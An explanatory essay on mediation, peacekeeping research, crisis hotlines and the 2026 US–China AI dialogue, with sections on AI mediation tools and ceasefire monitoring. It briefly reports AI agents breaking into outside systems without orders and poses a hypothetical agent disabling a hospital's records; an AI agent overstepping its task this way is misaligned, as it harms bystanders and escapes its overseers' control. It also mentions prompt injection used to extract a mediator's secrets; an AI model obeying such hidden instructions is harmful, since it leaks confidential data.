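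## Mediators and peacekeepers, and what AI adds to their work

Two governments may both prefer peace to war and still fail to agree, because neither believes what the other says about its strength or intentions. Outside mediators and peacekeepers can sometimes help. A mediator joins the negotiations without the power to impose terms. Peacekeepers, who may be soldiers, police or unarmed observers, go to a conflict area to help a ceasefire hold, usually with the consent of the parties.

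### What a mediator adds

A mediator's simplest service is to carry messages. In 1980 the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations, and Algeria passed proposals between them until they agreed on the release of the American hostages in Tehran. A mediator can also propose terms. Argentina and Chile came close to war in December 1978 over islands at the southern tip of South America, then accepted mediation by the Pope. His proposal singled out one of the many settlements that both might have preferred to war. It also gave the two governments political cover, since an Argentine leader could make concessions to the Pope that he could not make to Chile. Even so, Argentina did not sign a treaty until 1984, after its military government had fallen.

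Conveying information about strength is harder. In the earlier example of the gamble, A could offer B 0.5 of the prize, which B would always accept, or 0.2, which B would reject if it had a hidden capability. Suppose a mediator knows whether B has this capability. Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) argues that A will not believe a mediator who cares only about peace. Such a mediator loses nothing by always telling A that B is strong, because the larger offer never leads to war. A learns nothing from this and gambles as before. A mediator who shares A's interests would say that B is strong only when it is, since a false report would lead A to give away 0.3 unnecessarily. A can believe this mediator, so it offers 0.5 if B is strong and 0.2 if not, and avoids war either way.

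Kydd's result concerns a single dispute. A mediator who expects to work on many disputes has a reason to protect its reputation for honesty, even if it favours neither side. The mediator also needs a source of knowledge other than B's word, because a weak B would bluff to the mediator too. A state with spy satellites has such a source, but a small neutral country usually doesn't. B could also demonstrate its capability to the mediator in confidence. If B's strength lies in a cyber weapon, the mediator could then tell A that the weapon exists without revealing which flaw to repair. But B would have to trust the mediator completely, so it would be least willing to choose one who shares A's interests.

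### Settlements that fail after the mediator leaves

Mediators with money or military power can also change what the parties gain from a settlement. Kyle Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) found that mediation makes peace more likely in the short run but often leaves a settlement that is more fragile later. Aid and threats hold the parties to terms they would not otherwise accept, but the mediator's attention eventually moves elsewhere.

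In the first section's example, A would accept no less than 0.5. If a mediator persuades it to take 0.42 by adding aid worth 0.1 a year, A has 0.52 and keeps the peace. When the aid stops, A has only 0.42 and would do better by fighting. The two sides' relative strength can also change after they sign, and a mediator who hurried the talks may have ended the fighting before it showed them how strong each was. Ceasefires reached under outside pressure fail more often.

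Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025. They agreed to a ceasefire in Malaysia after President Trump threatened to hold up trade deals with both, and signed a broader declaration in October. Heavy fighting resumed in December. The pressure may still have saved lives in July. Beardsley's dilemma is that people die while a mediator waits for a more durable settlement. Mediators also tend to take on disputes that the parties could not settle alone, so some of the later failures would probably have happened anyway.

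### What peacekeepers change

Peacekeepers can reduce the fear of surprise attack. Suppose that with tanks on an open border, A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but 0.45 if B did, and that fighting would lose each side 0.1 of the value of what they dispute. No settlement would satisfy both. If a patrolled buffer zone gives the side under attack enough warning to change A's chances to 0.68 and 0.52, both would accept any settlement that gives A a share between 0.58 and 0.62. Patrols can also establish that a shot across the line was one soldier's mistake, and an attacker who has to drive through another country's troops risks a quarrel with that country. But a buffer zone gives no extra warning of a missile or a cyberattack.

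Peacekeepers can offer protection only as long as the host country lets them stay. In May 1967 Egypt told the United Nations to withdraw its force from the Sinai, the UN complied, and war with Israel began within three weeks. Egypt's demand did give Israel a kind of warning, which it would not have had if the force had not been there.

### Whether peace lasts longer with peacekeepers

Most of the statistical research is about civil wars. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna, 2004) compared 115 periods of peace in or after such wars, 41 of them with peacekeepers. War resumed in about 42 per cent of the cases without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of those with them, so at first sight the peacekeepers made almost no difference.

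Simply comparing wars with and without peacekeepers is misleading because peacekeepers do not go to wars at random. The comparison would overstate their effect if they went mainly where peace was already likely, and understate it if they went to the hardest cases. Fortna found signs of the second pattern. Peacekeepers arrived after only 11 per cent of the wars that one side had won outright, after which peace tends to last, but after more than 78 per cent of those that ended in an informal truce. A formal peace treaty did not make a mission more likely, so the UN was not simply choosing belligerents who had committed themselves to peace.

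She then estimated how the risk of renewed war varied with peacekeeping, controlling for how the war had ended, how long and deadly it had been, the country's development and several other conditions. After 1989, when most of the missions took place, the risk at any given time was almost 70 per cent lower with peacekeepers present. For example, a truce with a 10 per cent chance of collapse each year has about a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years. If peacekeepers cut the annual risk to 3.2 per cent, the chance of lasting five years rises to 85 per cent. When Fortna also credited missions with peace that held after they had left, the reduction was 84 per cent. For the whole period since 1947, the method used for the 70 per cent figure gave a reduction of about a third, which could have been due to chance.

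The results for the years after 1989 should also be treated with caution, because the analysis had only about 50 cases from that period. Statistical controls can account only for differences that researchers can measure, which do not include a government's private wish for peace. This matters because, as The World (2020) explains, peacekeepers usually need an invitation from at least one party, most often the government, and a government may invite them because it already expects the violence to subside.

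Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, lists several studies that agree with Fortna that peacekeeping reduces the risk of renewed war, but also two that found little evidence that it makes peace last longer. Barbara Walter, who reached one of the sceptical conclusions, later reviewed the research with Lise Howard and Fortna in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020). They conclude that the association between peacekeeping and peace is remarkably strong despite well-known problems with the studies. They want researchers to stop asking whether peacekeeping works and to find out which practices, mandates and local conditions make it work.

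### Troop numbers and deaths

*United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared the number of UN personnel with the number of civilians killed each month during African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Combatants killed fewer civilians as the UN committed more troops and police. They killed more where there were more unarmed observers, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities* points out. This need not mean that observers cause killings, since the UN may send them where violence is rising and the warring parties will not admit troops.

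*UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, a later study by the same researchers, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, looks at deaths in battle. It reports that fighting between a government and one rebel group killed almost 22 people a month on average when the UN had no troops there, and about six when it had 10,000. Larger numbers of police or observers did not reduce battle deaths in the same way. Troops can stand between the two sides, whereas police mostly work behind the front. Few missions have had 10,000 troops. The one in South Sudan had about 7,800 when the study was written, although the Security Council had authorised 12,500.

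The selection problem is different in these monthly figures. Voeten (2013), in *Does Peacekeeping Reduce Violence Against Civilians*, saw no sign that the UN reinforces missions when violence is low. He worried more that it sends troops after exceptionally bad months, when deaths would have fallen anyway, but he thought the researchers had largely dealt with this by modelling how violence changes over time. Matthew Kocher re-analysed the data and was not convinced that peacekeeping had much effect, according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*. Hultman and her co-authors replied in 2015.

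Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020), in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, studied changes in peacekeeper deployments that had causes unrelated to violence. African states take turns on the Security Council, and the more powerful ones get more peacekeepers sent to the places they care about. A war may therefore receive more troops simply because a particular country's turn has come. They compared violence as this influence came and went, and found that the additional peacekeepers did protect civilians. The method fails if a Council member also helps its favoured places in other ways, such as obtaining aid or putting diplomatic pressure on the fighters. Even so, it avoids the objection that peacekeepers follow the violence, and the earlier result holds.

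To estimate how much more the UN could have achieved, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, built a statistical model of how conflicts start, escalate, continue and recur. They used it to simulate the years from 2001 to 2013 under different peacekeeping policies, and explain the results in *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This* (2018). In their simulations, if the UN had stopped peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013. If it had instead sent well-funded missions with strong mandates to most conflicts, there would have been two or three major conflicts that year rather than six. That would have cost about $17 billion a year, roughly twice what the UN was spending.

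Over the 13 years this policy would have cost about $200 billion and prevented 150,000 deaths in battle, or one for every $1.3 million. The 150,000 is measured against no peacekeeping at all, so it includes some deaths that the UN's actual missions prevented. A more serious difficulty is that some of the six countries (Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria) might not have accepted a mission. Fortna found that states with large armies rarely accept peacekeepers, and she names Nigeria among those that resisted them in their own civil wars. The model therefore estimates the effect of a mission in Pakistan from missions in much weaker states.

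Researchers also disagree about which missions work best. Hegre and colleagues found that ambitious missions, with a mandate to change the situation, work best, whereas Fortna found the largest effects for observers and lightly armed peacekeepers and the smallest for missions that could impose peace by force. This may be partly because Fortna studied only what happens after a ceasefire. Missions that use force also have the worst prospects from the start, because the UN uses force where consent has already broken down.

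None of this applies directly to war between states. Fortna notes, for example, that a high death toll makes peace less stable after civil wars but more stable after wars between states, perhaps because former enemies in a civil war have to go on living together. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she studied ceasefires between states and found that peace lasted longer when agreements contained stronger provisions, such as demilitarised zones. This may be because states write strong agreements when they already mean to keep the peace. Fortna tried to control for how difficult each case was, but there have been few interstate wars since 1945.

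### The Security Council veto

A UN mission normally needs a resolution of the Security Council, which has 15 members. At least nine must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the resolution by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal can instead abstain, which does not block it. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the Council can usually discuss a war even when a veto prevents it from acting.

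Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on Ukraine the day after its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and it repeatedly protected the Syrian government during the civil war there. By September 2025 the United States had vetoed six resolutions calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. The research on peacekeeping therefore covers wars in which no permanent member objected strongly to a mission. If China and the United States fought over AI or Taiwan, either could block any force or inspection proposed in the Council.

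The founders of the UN knowingly accepted that the veto would prevent the Security Council from acting in disputes that divide the strongest states. A Council that could authorise force against a great power might start the war it was meant to prevent. The veto also keeps the strongest states in the UN, whereas the League of Nations had lost Japan, Germany and Italy.

States can get around a Security Council veto. In 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed action on their own attack on Egypt, the General Assembly created the force that Egypt expelled 11 years later. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend, so such a force needs the host's consent. States can also act outside the UN. When the threat of a Soviet veto kept the UN from policing the peace between Egypt and Israel, the two countries and the United States set up the Multinational Force and Observers,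 which has been in the Sinai since 1982. An ad hoc body can thus last for decades, at least when both parties want it and a great power keeps funding it.

### Cuts at the UN and the turn to other mediators

The UN now has less capacity for peacekeeping, even where nobody objects to a mission. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut peacekeeping spending by about 15 per cent and send home around a quarter of its peacekeepers, some 13,000 to 14,000 of more than 50,000. The main reason was a shortfall in contributions, above all from the United States, the largest contributor. The mission in Mali had already closed in 2023 at the government's demand. In August 2025, the Security Council voted to end the mission in southern Lebanon, which began in 1978, on 31 December 2026.

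The figures on battle deaths allow a rough estimate of how many more people could die after such cuts. If each additional thousand troops reduces deaths by the same percentage, cutting a mission from 10,000 to 7,500 would raise monthly deaths from six to about eight for each rebel group fighting the government. In a war with five such groups, that is about a dozen more deaths a month. This assumes that the troops caused the reduction and that the mission loses fighting units rather than administrators.

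Individual governments have taken over much of the mediation. Qatar, Egypt, Turkey and the United States brokered the ceasefire in Gaza in October 2025, and Qatar and Turkey mediated between Afghanistan and Pakistan in the same month. These governments have money, intelligence and influence that a UN envoy lacks. They also have their own interests. Kydd argues that such interests can make a mediator's information more believable to the side it favours and less acceptable to the other.

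The most ambitious new body is the Board of Peace, which came out of President Trump's plan for Gaza. In November 2025 the Security Council endorsed the Board and authorised an international force for the territory by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The Board's charter, which Trump and other leaders signed in January 2026, does not mention Gaza and gives the Board a general role in conflicts. It makes Trump chairman, subjects the Board's decisions to his approval and exempts members from the usual three-year term if they contribute $1 billion in the first year. The Board can move faster than the Council because only one person can block it, but his control also means that a government that distrusts him is unlikely to accept the Board as a mediator. The Board has no record yet, so it cannot be used to test Beardsley's finding.

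### AI that looks for common ground

An early test of AI as a mediator dealt with British public policy rather than war. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a policy question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group could agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose a winner as if the members had voted. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system produced a revised version.

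More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements also took account of the minority's criticisms. Results were similar in a sample of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. But the human mediators were other participants paid to do the job, so the result does not show that the system could replace a professional. The participants also had little to lose, since they did not have to give up territory or worry that the others were preparing an attack.

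The closest attempt to apply such methods to a war is *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025), by Konya, Thorburn and colleagues. Between April and July 2024, during the war, they worked with about 138 people from civil society, including Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. A language model helped draft statements, and the process favoured those with support on both sides. At least 84 per cent of participants on each side agreed with each statement in the final set, which included demands to world leaders. This high level of agreement came from people who had chosen to work for peace, and it bound neither the Israeli government nor Hamas.

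UN envoys had already used related software to consult the public. During the Libyan peace talks of 2020 and 2021, the UN mission held online dialogues with up to about 1,000 people at a time. Participants answered questions in their own words and rated one another's answers, and software grouped the results during the discussion. This let ordinary Libyans be heard in a negotiation that would otherwise have involved only armed groups and politicians. Many wanted elections, and the negotiators set them for 24 December 2021. The elections did not take place, because rival leaders could not agree on who was allowed to run and did not trust one another to accept the result. People without internet access could not join the dialogues, and some participants may have been too afraid of the country's many militias to say what they thought.

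### AI advice for negotiators

A mediator's staff could use a language model to compare drafts, search old agreements or suggest what to say next. Laboratory results for suggesting what to say are encouraging. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), by Tan, Westermann and colleagues, models and human annotators responded to 50 written disputes, and evaluators compared the responses without knowing who had written them. They rated the models' messages as good as or better than the humans' in 84 per cent of cases. Because the written disputes had no later rounds, the study could not test whether the advice would have helped the parties.

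A model's answers may also depend on the language of the question. Steinert and Kazenwadel, in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2024), asked an older model how many people had died in particular air strikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. The estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. Two delegations that checked the same incident with the same program could end up disagreeing more than before. Newer models may do better, and a mediator can reduce the problem by giving both sides the same sourced text, but someone has to think to test for it.

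Confidentiality is a harder obstacle. The most valuable thing a mediator knows is what each side would accept if it had to, and each side reveals this only if it expects the other not to find out. A commercial model may run on the servers of an American or Chinese company, where that company's government or hackers might get the data. Mediators can run an open-weight model on their own computers, though they would still have to protect those computers. Secrets can also leak through the model's answers. In a competition between AI negotiators organised by researchers at MIT, some entrants used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to hijack the system that reads it. A delegation could try the same on a mediator's assistant to extract what the other side had said. The assistant does not need authority to bargain or make commitments, even if governments may one day let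 AI systems do so on their behalf.

### Watching a ceasefire from a distance

Machines have monitored ceasefires for half a century. From 1976, American civilians ran electronic sensors in two mountain passes in the Sinai, and the United States reported the findings to Egypt and Israel. The method worked in a narrow area where each government wanted to know about the other's movements. From 2014, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) used cameras, acoustic sensors and long-range drones alongside hundreds of unarmed observers in eastern Ukraine. The observers recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations. Armed groups jammed and shot at the drones and turned patrols back at checkpoints, and the parties learned that a violation in the daily report usually had no consequences. The mission ended in March 2022 because the OSCE decides by consensus and Russia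 refused to renew it.

AI would help most by sorting through large volumes of material. Software can compare thousands of satellite images and pick out new trenches or moved artillery for a person to check. Fewer observers then have to enter dangerous places, which matters more as the UN sends peacekeepers home. In January 2026 Ukraine's allies declared in Paris that they would join an American-led system to monitor a ceasefire with Russia if the two sides agreed on one. The front there is more than 1,000 kilometres long and would be very hard to cover with patrols alone.

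The volume also increases the number of mistakes. Suppose acoustic sensors along such a front record 10,000 loud noises a day, of which 50 are shots, and software classifies 99 per cent of all noises correctly. It will report about 150 violations a day, about 100 of them false. A government that wants to resume the war could use any of these reports as an excuse. Human checking would remove most of the errors, but investigating more than a hundred reports a day along a front line would require many of the people the technology was supposed to replace. It is also hard to tell from sensor data who fired first, or on whose orders, and a drone cannot physically separate two armies as the troops in the study of battle deaths did.

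Better observation has little effect if nobody acts on it. Researchers at Yale University used satellite images to follow the siege of El Fasher in Sudan for more than a year and repeatedly warned of what would happen if the city fell. When it fell in October 2025, they identified signs of mass killing within days. The governments with influence over the attackers could see the same evidence but did not prevent the killing.

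AI that improves understanding between governments has a similar limit. In the earlier example of a shift in power, both sides knew every number, and peace failed only because the rising state could not commit itself to keeping its promise. A perfect summary of each side's position would give them no new information. A mediator could help only by finding a guarantor, such as an outside power that would punish the stronger state for breaking its promise. That power would need the means and the will to do so years later.

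## Crisis channels and rules of conduct between rivals

Rivals can also deal with each other without a mediator. Some have set up a line for messages in a crisis, and some have agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Both arrangements can keep a mistake from turning into a war, though neither settles the underlying dispute.

### What a message can change

In the earlier crisis example, A attacked if it thought the chance of an imminent attack by B was above one in 19, or about 5 per cent, and an alarm raised that chance to about 9 per cent. Suppose A can call B before acting. If the alarm is false, B can give a convincing explanation nine times out of ten, for instance by pointing to an exercise that A's satellites can find. If B is about to attack, it can invent an equally convincing story only two times out of ten. A convincing explanation then lowers the chance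 of an attack to about 2 per cent, and A waits. If B could lie as convincingly as it tells the truth, the same explanation would leave the chance at 9 per cent, and A would attack. A crisis channel therefore helps mostly when an innocent government can offer evidence that the other side can check.

An unanswered call is more alarming the more reliable the line has been. Without a convincing explanation, A's estimate rises to 44 per cent. If B seldom answered the line anyway, A would learn little from the silence and its estimate would stay at about 10 per cent, which is still enough for A to attack.

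A government can also use a channel to give warning, for example of a missile test, so that the test does not cause alarm. A channel can give leaders more time to decide, because a leader who has asked a question has a reason to wait for the reply. But an attacker could use that time to finish its preparations.

### Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. Two days later, Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his agreement to withdraw the missiles, partly because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic cable. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, so that leaders would write carefully and translators would have time to work. Operators tested it every hour, often by sending passages of literature.

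American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a major crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Soviet forces nearby could watch what the aircraft did. The hotline was less useful in December 1979, when President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan president.

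The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was meant to stop US and Soviet warships from cutting across each other's paths and their aircraft from flying low over the other side's decks. It required commanders to keep clear of the other side's ships, not to aim guns or missiles at them, and to announce dangerous exercises in advance. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, though improving relations between the superpowers may explain part of the change. The rules could not prevent deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow considered their route illegal.

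Nuclear risk-reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle more routine messages. Their staff work day and night, exchanging notices about missile launches and, when treaties require it, about the weapons each side holds. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. In 2016 the United States used this link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia continued to deny that it had interfered.

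A warning also has to reach the right people inside a government. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators thought might be an American missile. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear strike.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

American officials have often found it hard to reach their Chinese counterparts in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American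 defence secretary.

China has also cut contacts on purpose. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Beijing suspended the military line in August 2022, after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to discuss faster ways of exchanging information, after the two governments promised at the September summit to speed up this work.

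Chinese officers have compared crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. They want American patrols near China's coast to stop, and a line that made the patrols safer might encourage more of them. The Soviet Union disliked American patrols too, but its own ships shadowed American fleets, so both navies gained from rules for these encounters. Refusing a call is also an easy way for Beijing to protest. And in a crisis, Chinese officers may be unable to say anything until the party leadership has decided on a position, which takes time.

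Routine use also seems to help. India's and Pakistan's directors of military operations have a hotline that their staffs use regularly. On 10 May 2025, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart to agree to end four days of fighting. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop, so the hotline probably did not persuade them. But the two officers knew whom to call and had the authority to give orders.

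These cases do not prove that routine contact makes a crisis line work, since governments that already want to avoid war are also more likely to keep talking. Even so, American and Soviet officers kept meeting under the Incidents at Sea agreement after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were very poor. None of the unanswered calls to Beijing came when nuclear war seemed close, as it did during the Cuban missile crisis, and China might answer a call in that situation.

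### Pledges about AI and weapons

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Both governments called the talks constructive, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the outcomes modest. China signalled a second round that August, in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but President Biden left office before one took place.

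On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) notes that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. The pledge required little of either government, because neither had proposed letting software decide on a launch. It covers only the final decision, so AI could still write the report that persuades a leader to launch. Neither government can check whether the other complies.

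Larger groups of states have made voluntary declarations about military AI in general. The United States launched one in 2023 that almost 60 states eventually endorsed, but China and Russia did not. Under this declaration, governments should test their systems, have senior officials review the most consequential ones and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An early version also included a provision on human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text does not.

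A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

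The Dutch defence minister compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, because no government wants to limit itself while its rivals do not. This doesn't fully explain the refusals, since the declarations are not binding and governments give up very little by signing. The US position also changed with the administration. The declarations may still help allies agree on how to test weapons, but the two countries with the most advanced AI have not signed the latest one.

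### The US–China dialogue of 2026

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI. China announced it as a formal result of their summit, while the United States at first issued no statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. In an interview for Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman said that such talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust. That interest grew over the summer, when American AI agents broke into outside systems without orders.

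The two governments settled the details in September, during trade talks. According to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the dialogue and had already held a first session. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, each government published its own account:

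| | White House fact sheet | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange of views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI) | Exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

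The American wording comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and, for terminology, a Foreign Ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The texts agree on everything practical but commit the two sides to little. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

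The leaders seemed to want different things from the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, whereas Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Bessent was more specific, suggesting that the talks cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In a speech on 10 November, he added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

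Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These promises differ in scope. Some air-defence systems can already fire at incoming missiles without a fresh human order, which the first promise would forbid and the other two would probably allow.

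The Chinese account is broader and less definite. Global Times (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This account does not mention military decisions or present the remark as an agreement. A human can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by approving a list of targets too quickly to check it. Trump told reporters that the leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the White House had not answered questions about the agreement when Frudd (2026) reported on it in *Bessent*.

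On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Trump and Xi next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026, which Trump says Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026).

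### What the AI channel still needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent is collecting data on drug prices. It breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and disables the patient records, so ambulances have to go elsewhere. Chinese and American warships are facing each other near Taiwan that week. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and have to decide whether it is the start of a larger attack.

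Washington can explain such events only if it knows about them, so it needs a law requiring companies to report them quickly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would need this before the channel could work. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the company might not have to report the Chengdu case. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, so Beijing could know about the damage long before Washington knew the cause. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the model's developer might never learn of the incident.

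Washington and Beijing also need a threshold for using the channel. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised entry into the other country's systems could be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the accidental shutdown of a hospital. Under Triolo's lower threshold, one government could warn the other before a break-in caused harm, but there would also be many trivial messages, and officials who receive too many may stop reading them carefully. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would quickly refer incidents that affect nuclear command systems to the two leaders.

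Whoever receives the message then has to understand it. In the hospital case, an official on night duty would have to read the agent's logs and judge whether it was still active. The Asia Society paper argues that the people with the expertise to do this are not the ones with authority. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models but cannot block their release. The Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and little background in AI. China has no body with clear power to evaluate the most advanced models. The paper blames a similar gap for the end of the Geneva channel after the change of American president, though a new administration that wanted the talks could have appointed new staff.

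Protecting secrets is harder because of the transparency–security trade-off. China would want the agent's full records, which might reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it can exploit. China's own evidence might reveal how well it monitors its networks. A first message could give only the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used and instructions for stopping it. Washington could also hand over every password the agent stole and every hidden entry point it left behind. A spy agency that had ordered the break-in would lose valuable access this way, so the list would be evidence of Washington's innocence, though not proof, since an agency might have kept other ways in.

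Finally, the channel needs rules for replying. The receiving government could promise to acknowledge any message within an hour, even if only to say that it was investigating, and both governments could agree that a warning is not an admission of fault. Regular tests would show whether the channel was staffed. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something.

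China cancelled meetings under that agreement too in August 2022, so regular meetings alone will not keep a channel open. A civilian channel might survive a quarrel over Taiwan better than a military one. But the present dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If either government walked out over tariffs, the other might have nobody to call about the hospital unless the two had agreed beforehand to keep the incident line open.

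## Why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons

Governments can keep an incident channel open while revealing little about their forces. A limit on weapons requires more openness, because each side must be confident that the other isn't secretly building what it promised to give up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare arms races to war, because both waste resources that an agreement would save. Yet in 2016 governments spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces, mostly without agreed limits.

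Rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, apparently because each fears the other will cheat. Inspections can dispel that fear and cost almost nothing compared with an arms race. But governments often refuse them because of the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection that proves compliance may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state.

### How inspection can prevent a deal

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model fits the first section's example. Suppose A wants B to give up a new weapon. Without a deal, an arms race costs each side 0.1, which leaves A with 0.5 and B with 0.3. If B signs a deal and cheats unnoticed, it ends up with 0.7. If A notices, the deal collapses and B gets 0.3. When A detects cheating with probability t, B can expect

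0.7(1 − t) + 0.3t = 0.7 − 0.4t

from cheating, and it complies only if the deal gives it at least that much. A will not leave B more than 0.5, because A can get 0.5 for itself in an arms race. A deal is therefore possible only if t is at least 0.5.

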